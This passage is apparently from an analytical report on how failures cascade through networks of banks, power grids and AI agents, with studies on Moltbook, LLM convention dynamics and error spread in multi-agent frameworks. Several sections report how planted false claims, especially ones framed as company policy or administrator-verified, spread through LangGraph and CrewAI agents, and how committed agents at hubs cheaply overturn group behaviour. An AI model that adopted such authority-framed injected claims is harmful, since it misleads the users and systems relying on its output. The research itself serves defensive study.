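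*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes mini flash crashes to the fragmented US market and its order-routing rules. The rules normally prevent an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays. A trader can avoid this check with an intermarket sweep order, which the exchange executes immediately because the trader promises to send orders to the better prices elsewhere. But the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, so a large sweep order can use up many of the waiting offers on one exchange while other exchanges still have better ones.

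In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) instead emphasise liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. They studied 100 heavily traded US stocks and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The increase is not good evidence of a trend, since 492 of the 2021 events took place on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which traders who bet on a fall have to buy as the price rises.

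Large price jumps tended to follow relatively little trading, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened before the events began. This suggests traders had cancelled many of their waiting orders, so a modest order was enough to move the price. Most events happened shortly after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 16:00, when there are often few waiting orders. Henrichs and colleagues cite an earlier study in which single large orders triggered 60 percent of the events in 2007 and 2008.

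The evidence for thin liquidity is stronger than the evidence for an all-machine crowd, because the widening gap was measured, whereas a model assumes the crowd. But thin liquidity does not rule out a cascade. Programs may cancel their orders because they see others cancelling, which would be contagion through a shared medium before the price starts to fall. Henrichs and colleagues do not exclude other mechanisms either. To find out how often such cascades occur, an analyst would need a record of every order and cancellation, with the trader's identity and timestamps accurate enough to show who acted first.

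### How fast links between AI agents change

A map of last week's links helps to predict this week's cascade only if the links last. *Structural Exposure and Subsequent Neighborhood Stability in Temporal Networks* (2026) measures a node's turnover between two periods as

D = 1 − (neighbours in both periods) / (neighbours in either period).

If an agent contacts P, Q and R on Monday and Q, R and S on Tuesday, it contacts two of its four neighbours on both days, so D is 0.5. D is 1 if all of Tuesday's neighbours are new.

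Turnover between two days can be high even when no relationships have ended. Suppose an agent has a fixed set of partners and contacts each of them on a random tenth of days. Of the partners it contacts on at least one of two days, only about 5 percent will appear on both, so D will be about 0.95. Longer windows reduce this problem. The analyst can also compare the overlap with that in randomly rewired networks, as *Extracting behavioural properties from face-to-face interactions temporal networks* (2026) does for contacts between people.

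On Moltbook, the evidence about leading agents is better than the evidence about individual links. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of comments and replies for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank. They found the largest gap between neighbouring scores and called the agents above it supernodes. No day had more than nine supernodes, and different agents held these positions on different days. Part of this turnover may be chance, because some gap is always the largest, so the method identifies a supernode even on days when no agent stands out.

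Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*. They report that hubs dominated the forum in all eight weeks they studied, and the Gini coefficient of the agents' degrees never fell below 0.59. Both findings can be true if the forum always has hubs but different agents are the hubs at different times.

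Many agents also left altogether, which removed all their links from the network. Zerhoudi and colleagues followed 53,809 agents that had acted at least five times, and 92.7 percent of them were inactive for the last two days of a 40-day period. Some of these agents may have returned later, but De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 and fell by more than a factor of ten within eight months.

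Changes to the platform account for part of the turnover. Moltbook's agents regularly download and follow an instruction file from the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that a redesign of this file after 1 March halved daily posts. Such a change affects many links at once through a common cause, unlike a deliberate decision by an agent to drop a partner after a failure.

None of these studies measures how long a typical link between two agents lasts. An analyst could estimate this by taking pairs of agents that are both still active and counting how many are in contact again after a day, a week and a month. Until someone does this, a list of Moltbook's hubs from last month is a poor guide to which agents could spread a failure today.

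## Testing how much the network alone predicts

Even a complete, current map of links does not show how much of a cascade's size is due to the links and how much to the actors. An analyst can find out by varying the links and the actors separately in a simulation or a test environment. This is easier with AI agents than with banks, because an engineer can copy the same agent into many networks and run the same failure hundreds of times.

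### The test

The analyst chooses one outcome, such as the share of agents that end up repeating an error, and then takes four steps:

1. Keep the actors and change the network. For example, run the same twelve agents in a ring, in a star and with every agent linked to every other, starting from the same error.
2. Keep the network and change the actors, for instance by replacing their language model, instructions or thresholds.
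3. Compare the real network with random networks in which every actor has as many incoming and outgoing links as before.
4. Calculate how much of the variation in the outcome the networks explain and how much the actors explain.

In step 3, the analyst picks two links at random, say A to B and C to D, and swaps their ends so that A links to D and C to B. Many such swaps randomize the network but preserve its degrees, the number of links into and out of each actor. If cascades are still as large as before, the degrees were enough to predict their size. They aren't always enough, as Allen and Gale's model shows for four regions linked either in a ring or in two separate pairs. Each region has one debtor and one creditor in both arrangements, and a single swap turns the ring into the pairs, but all four regions fail in the ring and only two fail in the pairs.

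For step 4, let Yₙₐ be the average outcome with network n and actors a. The share of the variation that the networks explain is

A Σₙ (Ȳₙ − Ȳ)² / Σₙ Σₐ (Yₙₐ − Ȳ)²,

where A is the number of different sets of actors, Ȳₙ is the average for network n and Ȳ is the average of all outcomes. The share for the actors follows in the same way. Apart from random differences between runs, the rest comes from particular combinations, as when a network protects one kind of agent but exposes another.

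These shares depend on which networks and actors the analyst includes. If the analyst compares three almost identical networks, the differences between them will explain almost nothing, however much links matter in general. The networks and actors should therefore cover the range that the analyst expects in practice.

### Four language models on four networks

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports results that suit this calculation. In its simulations, two linked agents each choose one of two words and succeed if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and chooses according to tables of probabilities that an earlier study extracted from four language models. Simulating 10,000 agents is practical because no language model has to run live.

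Each population starts in agreement on one word, except for committed agents that always choose the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. The following figures are medians over the word pairs. In these runs, the committed agents are placed at random and the population starts with the word it tends to prefer.

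| Language model | Four links each | Nearly equal degrees | Some large hubs | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |

By the formula above, the language model explains 87 percent of the variation in this table, the network 3 percent and their combination 10 percent. When the population starts with the word it likes less, the shares are 65, 22 and 13 percent.

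The figure of 3 percent understates the effect of the network because that effect runs in opposite directions for different models. When everyone is linked, Phi-4 agents hold out against more than twice as many committed agents as when each has four links, but Llama agents hold out against fewer. An engineer who tested only one of these models would therefore be wrong about whether extra links make a convention safer for the other.

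Passaro and colleagues also ran a strict version of step 3, in which every agent keeps its number of links but gets new partners before each interaction. In the two networks without large hubs, Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" always reached agreement when their partners were fixed and never did when their partners changed. These networks were already random apart from each agent's number of links, so the difference came from keeping the same partners, not from any special arrangement of links. Hubs also reached a success rate of 80 percent slightly earlier than agents with few links. Their lead was almost the same with changing partners, so the number of links was enough to account for it.

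### Where the error starts

Where an error starts can matter more than the shape of the network. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, compared starting points in two frameworks for organising AI agents, LangGraph and CrewAI. Both have a star topology, in which a supervisor at the hub exchanges messages with workers. In LangGraph, an error that started at the hub spread to all agents, while one that started at a worker reached 9.7 percent of them. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 percent.

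Position may not explain the whole difference, because a supervisor also has a different role from a worker. Workers might accept a claim from a supervisor that they would question from another worker. An engineer could separate the two effects by giving the hub an ordinary worker's instructions and repeating the test.

The same study also found large differences between systems with the same topology. When Xie and colleagues presented a false claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final output in every LangGraph run but in only 32 to 52 percent of CrewAI runs, depending on the task. Wording also mattered. In LangChain, a framework that passes work along a chain, the bare claim succeeded in at most 3.3 percent of runs, but the version that appealed to authority succeeded in 85 to 97 percent.

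Xie and colleagues also fitted a simple contagion model to the spread of errors in several topologies. The fitted curves follow the measured ones closely, but they had to fit a separate probability of passing on the error for each topology, from 0.37 in a mesh to 0.92 in a chain. If topology alone explained the differences in spread, the same probability should have worked for every topology.

Passaro and colleagues avoid the problem of different roles by having agents at hubs follow the same rules as the others. On their network with large hubs, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they were placed at hubs, 16 percent at random positions and 35 percent at low-degree nodes. The order was the same for every language model and word pair, apart from ties.

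Most of this advantage disappears if the analyst counts links instead of agents. The simulation picks links at random and lets the agents at both ends interact, so an agent with 55 links takes part in more than twelve times as many interactions as one with four. The analyst can use the published degrees to estimate what share of all link ends the committed agents held at the tipping point.

| Position of committed agents | Share of agents needed | Average links per committed agent | Share of all link ends |
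|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 54 | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 8.6 | 16% |
| Low-degree nodes | 34.9% | about 4.1 | 17% |

On the network with nearly equal degrees, a similar estimate gives about 13 percent for all three positions. The committed agents' share of the conversation therefore seems to decide the outcome, at least in the median case, and an agent's degree is enough to predict its contribution. So occupying hubs is much cheaper for an attacker who pays for each agent, but not for one who pays for each message.

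### More links or more messages

Whether a denser network is more dangerous depends on the same distinction. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026), an agent that receives a false claim adopts it with probability q. If every link carries the same exposure τ, the number of new adopters per adopter grows at first by a factor of

qτρ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network. When every agent has k links, ρ is simply k. With q = 1/3 and τ = 0.12, the factor is 0.64 for 16 links and 1.20 for 30, so adding links turns a dying error into a growing one.

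The result changes if each sender has a fixed budget b that it divides equally among its recipients. If every agent has at least one recipient, the weights of each agent's links add up to b, so the weight matrix has a spectral radius of b. The growth factor is then qb, regardless of how many links the network has.

Topology can still affect the size of a cascade when it does not affect this threshold. In simulations with 32 agents and the growth factor fixed at 1.2, the chance that at least seven agents adopted the error ranged from 16 to 28 percent, depending on the number of links.

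Niu and colleagues then tested six agents, all copies of the language model grok-4.3, on 36 invented tasks. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent, and a neighbour's report had a stated reliability of 80 percent. One agent always started with a false answer.

| Network | Links per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
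|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Everyone linked | 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

The constant share shows that extra links spread the error by exposing more neighbours, without making each one more likely to adopt it. But the design almost guaranteed this result, because the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, and two of the six private sources were less reliable than a neighbour's report, so a third of the agents adopted the error. The experiment does not show how agents behave when nobody tells them how reliable each source is.

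In the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues ran to the end, the error reached 20 percent of the other agents in the ring and 33 percent in each of the two denser networks. In a ring, an agent that rejects the error can keep it from reaching the agents behind it.

Extra links also help agents by letting them compare more answers. If each answer has a 65 percent chance of being correct and errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, networks with 16 to 24 links per agent meet this target while keeping the growth factor below 1, but no network does both when q = 2/3. Correlated errors, which Kim, Garg and colleagues found among language models, would reduce the benefit of asking more neighbours.

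For step 1 of the test, the analyst should state whether the number of messages changes along with the network. Ideally, the comparison includes one version with a fixed number of messages per link and another with a fixed number per sender.

### A formula that explained 12 percent

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) appears to offer the strongest evidence against prediction from topology. Its agents answered questions about 56 human values, such as national security or ambition, after reading other agents' answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers pushed one agent towards an extreme view and measured how far the final answers moved. They also measured each agent's susceptibility β, the change in its score per one-point change in the average score of the answers it reads.

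Their formula predicts the effect on the final answers as

βR / (1 + d),

where R is the share of final agents that the error can reach and d is the number of agents that the disturbed agent reads. Over 144 combinations of value, network and starting position, it explained only 12 percent of the variation. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.67 in meshes and 0.52 in chains, but −0.23 in stars.

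However, topology could predict more than 12 percent, because the formula uses very little of it. The formula gives the same prediction for one step as for three, although if β is 0.56, a disturbance should shrink to about 18 percent of its original size (0.56³) after three steps. It also ignores how many other answers the later agents read.

The formula may fail in star networks because it underestimates the danger of a cascade starting at the hub. Suppose a hub reads five agents, each of which reads only the hub. The hub scores β/6 and the others β/2, so the hub looks like the least dangerous starting point. Yet Liu and colleagues found that disturbances at central agents had larger effects than those at outer agents. A method that follows influence along each path, as DebtRank does, would be a fairer test.

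The 12 percent also depends on β, the models' susceptibility, so it does not measure the contribution of topology alone. Susceptibility varied widely between models, averaging 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. After three steps in a chain, about 3 percent of a disturbance would remain with Llama and 22 percent with Gemma.

The task can also change how agents behave in the same network. In a writing test, one agent planned an essay, another drafted it and a third revised it. Liu and colleagues instructed only the planner to favour national security, which had a β of 0.81. At that β, two more steps should have reduced the effect by about a third, but both the plans and the final essays scored 7 out of 7 for endorsing national security. The scale may have hidden some weakening because the plans were already at its maximum.

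### Measuring how one agent responds

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured a response function for AI agents instead of assuming a threshold. The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small model with seven billion parameters. The researchers prompted the model to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. They showed it a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether to share it.

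The response function f(m, k) is the probability of sharing a post when m of k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times for each pair of m and k on each of four posts, which keeps the standard error below 3.6 percentage points. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, using about two million queries per post.

When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Neither the fraction nor the number of contacts who had shared a post was enough to predict whether the agent would share it.

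| Contacts | Fraction at which sharing becomes more likely than not | Equivalent number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

The middle column would stay constant if the agents followed a fixed fraction, and the last column would stay constant if they followed a fixed number. The experiment does not show why the model behaves this way, but twenty supporters may look like better evidence than two.

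In the simulated networks, agents with many contacts also get more chances to share, because they decide again each time another contact does so. The probability of having shared by the time m contacts have shared is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) (1 − f(2, k)) … (1 − f(m, k)).

If f were 5 percent at every step, the probability that an agent had shared would be 10 percent after two contacts and 64 percent after twenty. Testing each agent only once would not reveal this increase.

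A post's content affected sharing most among agents with few contacts. When one of three contacts had shared a post supporting gun ownership, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for the other posts. In a random network with an average of two links per agent, the gun post nearly met Watts's cascade condition. Its reach jumped to 73 percent of agents when 1.6 percent started with it, while the reach of the other posts grew gradually as the starting percentage increased.

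### From one agent to a whole network

Baumann and Starnini used the measured responses to predict cascades with a mean-field calculation, which replaces individual agents with averages. Let s be the share of agents that start the cascade, and u the probability that a link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

u = s + (1 − s) Σₖ [k p(k) / z] A(k, u),

where p(k) is the share of agents with k contacts and z is the average number of contacts. A(k, u) is the probability that an agent with k contacts shares when each of the other k − 1 has done so with probability u. The analyst starts with u = 0 and applies the equation repeatedly until u stops changing.

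Suppose every agent has three contacts, and the probability that it has shared is 0.3 once one contact has shared, 0.8 once two have and 1 once all three have. Then A is 0.3 × 2u(1 − u) + 0.8u². If 5 percent of agents start the cascade, u settles at about 12 percent. Applying the same probabilities to all three contacts gives a final cascade of about 16 percent of agents.

The method predicted cascades among 1,000 AI agents well, including the starting share at which they tipped. Two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted. The method was likely to predict well because the agents had no memory and saw only a post and two numbers, so they could not respond to anything else.

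The failures of simpler predictions are more informative. Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts, so that an agent's decision depended only on the fraction. On a network with hubs, this average predicted a large cascade from almost any starting share, whereas the measured responses required a starting share of 4 to 13 percent. Because the average gave equal weight to every number of contacts that occurred, agents with at least ten contacts had 94 percent of the weight but made up only 11 percent of the population. Other weightings also left errors.

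Baumann and Starnini derived an approximate formula for the error in the predicted cascade size:

error ≈ Σ W(m, k) δF(m, k),

summed over all values of m and k. Here δF is the difference between the true and the averaged response. The weight W reflects how often the cascade produces a situation with m sharing contacts out of k, and how much further spreading follows. Part of W contains the factor 1/(1 − G), where G is the number of further links to sharers that one extra such link creates. If G is 0.9, this factor is 10, so predictions are least reliable close to a tipping point.

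Topology helps determine W, but δF depends on the actors and cannot be inferred from topology. Because W is never negative, the average predicts too much or too little spread depending on the sign of δF. On the sparsest network, the average overestimated the spread of three posts but underestimated that of the gun post by up to 50 percentage points, so no correction based on the network alone could have fixed both errors.

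A single measure of how strongly agents respond to their number of contacts is not enough. The measure was almost the same for all four posts, but the error relative to it differed by a factor of about two on the same network. The important differences in response are those in situations that the cascade actually produces.

An analyst can still use topology to tell when averaging is risky. The error was zero when every agent had seven contacts. It grew to between 17 and 30 percentage points as Baumann and Starnini made the numbers of contacts more unequal while keeping the average at seven. The formula is only an approximation, and it fails when the true and averaged responses give very different predicted cascades, as they did on the network with hubs.

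These results come from one small model, one prompt and four posts. The agents had no memory and did not know which contacts had shared. With memory, an agent's answer to one request could affect its next, so multiplying the probabilities would no longer be correct. Agents that learn could also change their response from one cascade to another. Sharing may have been increased by the treatment of refusals, because a coin flip decided whenever the model declined to answer yes or no five times in a row, while a real agent that refused would not share the post. The percentages may therefore not apply to larger models or to agents in use, but an engineer could measure those agents in the same way.

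### Banks and power grids

For some questions the analyst needs less than the topology. Glasserman and Young (2015), in *How Likely Is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, limit the possible contagion between banks without knowing who lent to whom. They use the clearing model, in which losses move between banks but do not grow. Suppose a bank has outside assets of c and a net worth of w, and owes a fraction β of its debts to other banks. Even if it loses all its outside assets, the other banks together bear at most

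β(c − w).

The failure cannot bring down every bank in a group whose combined net worth exceeds this limit, however the banks are linked. With c = €100 million, w = €5 million and β = 0.2, the limit is €19 million. If every other bank has a net worth of €5 million, at most three of them can fail. The pattern of links determines which banks fail, if any.

The limit does not hold if losses grow as they spread. Glasserman and Young emphasise that bankruptcy costs and falling valuations can cause this. The limit also does not apply to errors in information, such as a wrong price.

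Predicting blackouts in a power grid takes more information than its topology provides. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) calculated two measures from a grid's links alone and compared them with the size of simulated blackouts. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid and a standard test network. Targeted attacks did more damage than random failures by every measure, but which attacks were worst depended on the measure. For individual simulations, the topological measures correlated only mildly with blackout size, and the researchers concluded that relying on them could be misleading.

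When a power line fails, its load moves to the remaining routes according to their electrical properties, which can overload a distant line. A map of the wires therefore does not show which failures cause others. The same problem arises when a load balancer moves traffic from a failed server to others that have no direct link to it. In both cases, the analyst can disable one component in a simulation, measure the extra load on every other component, and use these effects as the links in the network.

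### When topology is enough

Predicting the size of a cascade always requires a contagion rule as well as the network's topology. But topology can explain why one network or starting point leads to more damage than another if the map of the network is complete, the actors respond alike, and neither the links nor the responses change during the cascade. The experiments with AI agents add two requirements. The map must show how much influence each link carries, including whether extra links add messages or split a fixed number of messages among more links. If the actors have different numbers of contacts, the contagion rule must correctly describe how their response depends on that number.

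Ranking a cascade's possible starting points requires less information than predicting its size. Passaro and colleagues found that hubs were the most effective position for all four language models, although the critical shares differed greatly. Predicting size requires accurate information about how the actors respond, especially near a tipping point.

*Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that meets these conditions. Identical agents try to agree on a meeting time by moving their estimates towards their neighbours'. They all have the same communication delay and the same amount of random noise. The researchers can then use the delay, the noise and the network's Laplacian matrix to calculate how one agent's large deviation raises the risk for another. This matrix has each agent's total link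 weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the individual link weights elsewhere.

Even in this model, the analyst must know the delay to judge whether a network is safe. Without noise, the agents reach agreement only if the delay is less than π/(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. Suppose each link has a weight of 1 per second and the delay is 0.1 seconds. If every agent is linked to every other, λ equals the number of agents, so at most 15 agents can reach agreement. In a ring, λ is never more than 4, so any number of agents can.

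An engineer can check with a few hundred queries whether an AI agent's response depends on how many neighbours it has. The engineer gives one agent 2 wrong sources out of 10, then 20 out of 100, and compares how often it fails. If the failure rates differ, a model based only on the fraction of failed neighbours will be unreliable in a network where agents have different numbers of neighbours.

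## When actors change their links or their behaviour

Most of the calculations so far keep the links and the actors' responses fixed while a failure spreads. But actors can adapt by changing their links or their behaviour, either in response to a cascade or in expectation of one. A program might drop a faulty supplier in the middle of a cascade, or a bank might choose its lenders with the next crisis in mind. An actor can also keep its links but change its response, as when a trading algorithm learns from its losses to sell earlier. As a result, the same starting network can lead to very different amounts of damage.

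### Cutting a link or moving the load

In the four-service network, if data feed A fails and no service reacts, the system loses 0.408 of its value. But stock planner C, which gets its prices from B, could stop using those prices or send its work to D instead.

| What C does | Final distress of B, C and D | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using B | 0.658, 0.395, 0.329 | 0.408 |
| Drops B before B's distress reaches it | 0.500, 0, 0.100 | 0.190 |
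| Drops B one round later | 0.620, 0.300, 0.274 | 0.356 |
| Moves its load to D, and D fails | 0.500, 0, 1.000 | 0.550 |

C avoids more than half of the loss if it drops B in time, but only about an eighth if it acts one round too late. Both figures assume that C can work without B's prices. If going without them causes C more distress than the 0.395 it would have reached anyway, dropping B does more harm than keeping it.

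Moving the load to D is better than doing nothing only if the extra work uses less than about 54 percent of D's capacity. The loss of 0.55 is also optimistic, because it holds only if C keeps working after D fails. If C comes to depend on D as heavily as it did on B, C's distress rises to 0.6, some of it passes back to B, and the total loss is 0.74.

The starting topology is the same in every row, so it cannot explain why one loss is almost three times another. The analyst also needs to know what makes C drop B, how fast C reacts, and how much spare capacity D has.

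Physicists call a network adaptive when the states of its nodes change its links and the links change the states. Gross and Blasius (2008) reviewed such models in *Adaptive coevolutionary networks*. In one model, healthy actors drop infected contacts and link to healthy ones instead. This makes it harder for an infection to start. But a widespread infection can persist even when it is not contagious enough to start a new outbreak.

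Cutting links stops simple contagion only if the actors are fast enough. Suppose a failure crosses a link at an average rate p, and the healthy actor at the other end cuts the link at an average rate w. If both happen at random times, the failure crosses before the link is cut with probability p/(p + w). In a random network with an average of four links per node, the growth factor is then 4p/(p + w), which falls below 1 only when actors cut links more than three times as fast as failures cross them.

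Under a threshold rule, cutting links can make the next cascade more likely. In Watts's model with a threshold of 0.18, a random network with an average of seven links per node has a growth factor of 0.57, so a global cascade is not possible. If operators alarmed by a failure remove two in every seven links at random, the average falls to five and the growth factor rises to 1.33, which makes a global cascade possible. The cuts remove possible sources of trouble, but they also leave many programs with so few links that the failure of one neighbour can bring them down.

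### When banks hoard cash

Banks cut links when they hoard cash. *Complexity, Concentration and Contagion* (Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, 2011) models how this spreads. Many banks borrow against collateral. The haircut is the gap between the collateral's market value and the cash a lender will give for it. When a rise in the haircut leaves one bank short of cash, it calls in its loans to other banks or shortens their terms. Those banks then do the same to their own borrowers.

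A bank that hoards cash harms its borrowers, so hoarding spreads along loans in the opposite direction to defaults, which harm lenders. An analyst who ranks banks by the damage their default would do may therefore miss a bank that borrows little but lends to many others.

Each bank in the model borrows equal amounts from all its lenders. Suppose a bank borrows €20 million and has €3 million of spare cash. With five lenders, it loses €4 million if one withdraws, and it has to call in loans of its own. With seven lenders, it loses only about €2.9 million, which its spare cash can cover. This is a threshold rule like Watts's, which Gai and colleagues build on. They also keep the network fixed, and once they have drawn a network and a first shock, these determine the rest of the cascade.

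The real network changed more than this. Gai and colleagues describe how lending between banks dried up in 2007 and 2008 while banks' reserves at central banks rose sharply, so that national systems effectively became stars with a central bank at the hub. A map of loans from early 2007 would have shown who could withdraw money from whom, but not where the money would go. Hoarding can also combine with other mechanisms. *Size and complexity in model financial systems* (Arinaminpathy, Kapadia and May, 2012) models hoarding together with falling asset prices and defaults.

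### Links chosen before the cascade

Banks also choose their links before any trouble starts, and the links that are best for each bank may be dangerous for the system. *Systemic Risk in Endogenous Financial Networks* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2014) presents a model in which lenders charge riskier borrowers more interest, but the interest covers only the lender's own risk. Suppose a bank lends €10 million to a borrower that has a 2 percent chance of defaulting, and a default would bring down the lender and cost its creditors another €30 million. The lender needs about €0.2 million in interest to cover its own expected loss, but the total expected loss is €0.8 million.

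Because of this gap, banks in the model may lend too much to one another and spread their loans over too few borrowers. Their choices can also produce a network with a small probability of complete meltdown. The banks' incentives make such a network robust yet fragile, so the old pattern might return if a regulator rearranged the links without changing the incentives.

Shareholders may even prefer that their bank's partners fail when it does. *Systemic risk shifting in financial networks* (2020) attributes this preference to shareholders' ability to pass losses on to creditors. Suppose two banks each fail 5 percent of the time, and a failure costs the other bank €20 million. If the failures are independent, there is a 4.75 percent chance that a given bank survives while the other fails, which costs its shareholders an expected €0.95 million. If the banks always fail together, that expected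 cost is zero, because the shareholders have already lost everything and the creditors bear the rest. If banks choose partners this way, a stress test that assumes independent failures would underestimate the risk of a joint collapse.

*Network Formation and Systemic Risk* (Erol and Vohra, 2014) models agents that weigh the risk of systemic failure against the benefits of trade. This trade-off can defeat a safety rule. In a simple example, 100 firms can form links worth 1 a year to each partner. A failure costs a firm 200, and linked firms all fail together.

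| Each firm's own risk of failure | Gain from joining all the others | Risk of joint failure | Expected cost of joint failure | What the firms do | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 63% | 127 | Stay apart | 1 |
| 0.2% | 99 | 18% | 36 | Link up | 18 |

At a risk of 1 percent, no smaller group is worth joining either. Suppose a regulator then introduces a rule that reduces each firm's own risk to 0.2 percent. A test on the existing network, in which the firms are separate, predicts one failure every five years. That would be correct if the firms stayed separate, but the rule also makes links worth having. The firms form a network in which the expected number of failures is 18 a year, 90 times what the test predicted.

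The firms in this example are still better off, since each gains more from trade than it expects to lose. Accepting more systemic risk is therefore not always a mistake, although it is a problem if the failures also harm people outside the network. Chang (2018) finds a related effect in a model of loans backed by collateral, where borrowers choose between safer counterparties and higher leverage. In this model, a policy that removes borrowers' worry about counterparties may increase systemic risk, but the effect disappears if the network is held fixed.

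### Steering banks away from dangerous links

A regulator can also try to change the actors' choices. In *DebtRank-transparency*, Thurner and Poledna (2013) simulated 100 banks that borrow from one another when they are short of cash. In the normal mode, a bank asks possible lenders in random order. In the transparent mode, it can see each lender's DebtRank and must ask the one with the lowest score first. This is because a borrower's default might bring down its lender, which does more damage if many other banks are exposed to that lender.

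In the normal mode, some cascades brought down 80 of the 100 banks. The largest in the transparent mode brought down 40, or about 30 when the scores were updated after every loan. Banks lent more to one another than in the normal mode, and the average time until the first default hardly changed (138.1 steps instead of 138.2). The rule therefore limited how far failures spread but did not prevent the first one.

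Despite the name, this tested an obligation as well as transparency. Borrowing from a dangerous lender mostly harms others, so banks that merely saw the scores might have ignored them. Thurner and Poledna suggest that, for real banks, the central bank should monitor loans and punish borrowers that do not look for safer lenders.

They later replaced the obligation with a tax. Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, set the tax on a new loan at

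ζ · max[0, Σᵢ pᵢ (V′R′ᵢ − V Rᵢ)],

where pᵢ is bank i's probability of default, Rᵢ its DebtRank and V the total value of the network. The primes mark the values after the loan, and ζ is the share of the extra expected loss that the bank has to pay. A loan that adds no systemic risk is tax-free.

The same formula can be used to price a link between programs. Suppose D in the four-service network starts supplying data to A, with an impact of 0.5. In the 2015 version of DebtRank, this raises the scores of B, C and D by 0.025, 0.089 and 0.188 and leaves A's unchanged. If the system is worth €10 million and each service has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, the new link adds about €30,000 to the expected annual loss. A company could charge this amount to the team that wants the link, or consider whether the link is worth that much.

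Poledna and Thurner tested the tax in a simulated economy with 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households. Each bank looked for the loan with the lowest total of interest and tax. The tax reduced the largest cascades from all 20 banks to fewer than half of them, while lending between banks stayed about the same. A flat tax of 0.2 percent on every loan greatly reduced lending but reduced losses only slightly, because it gave banks no reason to prefer one lender to another.

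In these results, banks paid 2 percent of the expected damage (ζ = 0.02). When they had to pay all of it, the system became even safer but lending fell sharply. So the claim that the tax does not reduce lending holds for a small tax that steers banks between lenders, but not for one that charges them the full expected damage.

Leduc and Thurner (2017), in *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks*, use a simpler model to show why steering can work. Lenders charge each borrower just enough to cover its risk of default, so they do not care which borrower they get, and many pairings are possible. Suppose the failure of lender P would cost the system 50 and that of lender Q would cost it 5. Borrower X has a 2 percent chance of defaulting and borrower Y has a 0.5 percent chance, and either default would bring down the lender. Pairing X with P and Y with Q has an expected cost of 0.02 × 50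 + 0.005 × 5 = 1.025. Swapping the borrowers reduces it to 0.35 with the same two loans. Leduc and Thurner prove that, in their model, the tax leaves only one equilibrium, the pairing with the least systemic risk for a given volume of lending.

After the 2008 crisis, regulators instead required systemically important banks to hold extra capital. Under the Basel III rules, this surcharge is 1 to 3.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Poledna, Bochmann and Thurner found in *Basel III capital surcharges for G-SIBs fail to control systemic risk* (2016) that the surcharges barely reduced losses in a version of the same simulated economy. Cascades of up to 20 banks still occurred. Doubling or tripling the surcharges reduced losses, but also reduced lending by roughly the same factor.

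Larger surcharges also led to bigger waves of defaults among firms. When a firm defaults, its bank loses capital and has to lend less to meet the requirement. Other firms then run short of cash, and some of them default too. A map of loans between banks would not show this cascade either, because it runs through the banks' response to the rule.

The comparison is less decisive than the title suggests. The simulated banks had no foreign business or complex products, so two of the five categories that Basel III uses to identify important banks had no weight. The researchers also wrote the rule by which the banks adapt. Under this rule, banks look for the cheapest offer but not for ways around the tax, which applies only to loans between banks. Real banks might lend less to one another and buy more of the same assets instead, which would create contagion through prices. Poledna and Thurner acknowledge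 that DebtRank would need extending if overlapping holdings had a large effect on the risk of default.

### Two kinds of AI investor in the same game

Actors can also learn a new response while their links stay the same. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares two kinds of AI investor in a game about a mutual fund. The game has no map of individual links, and all the investors are in the same position. They affect one another only through a shared medium, the fund.

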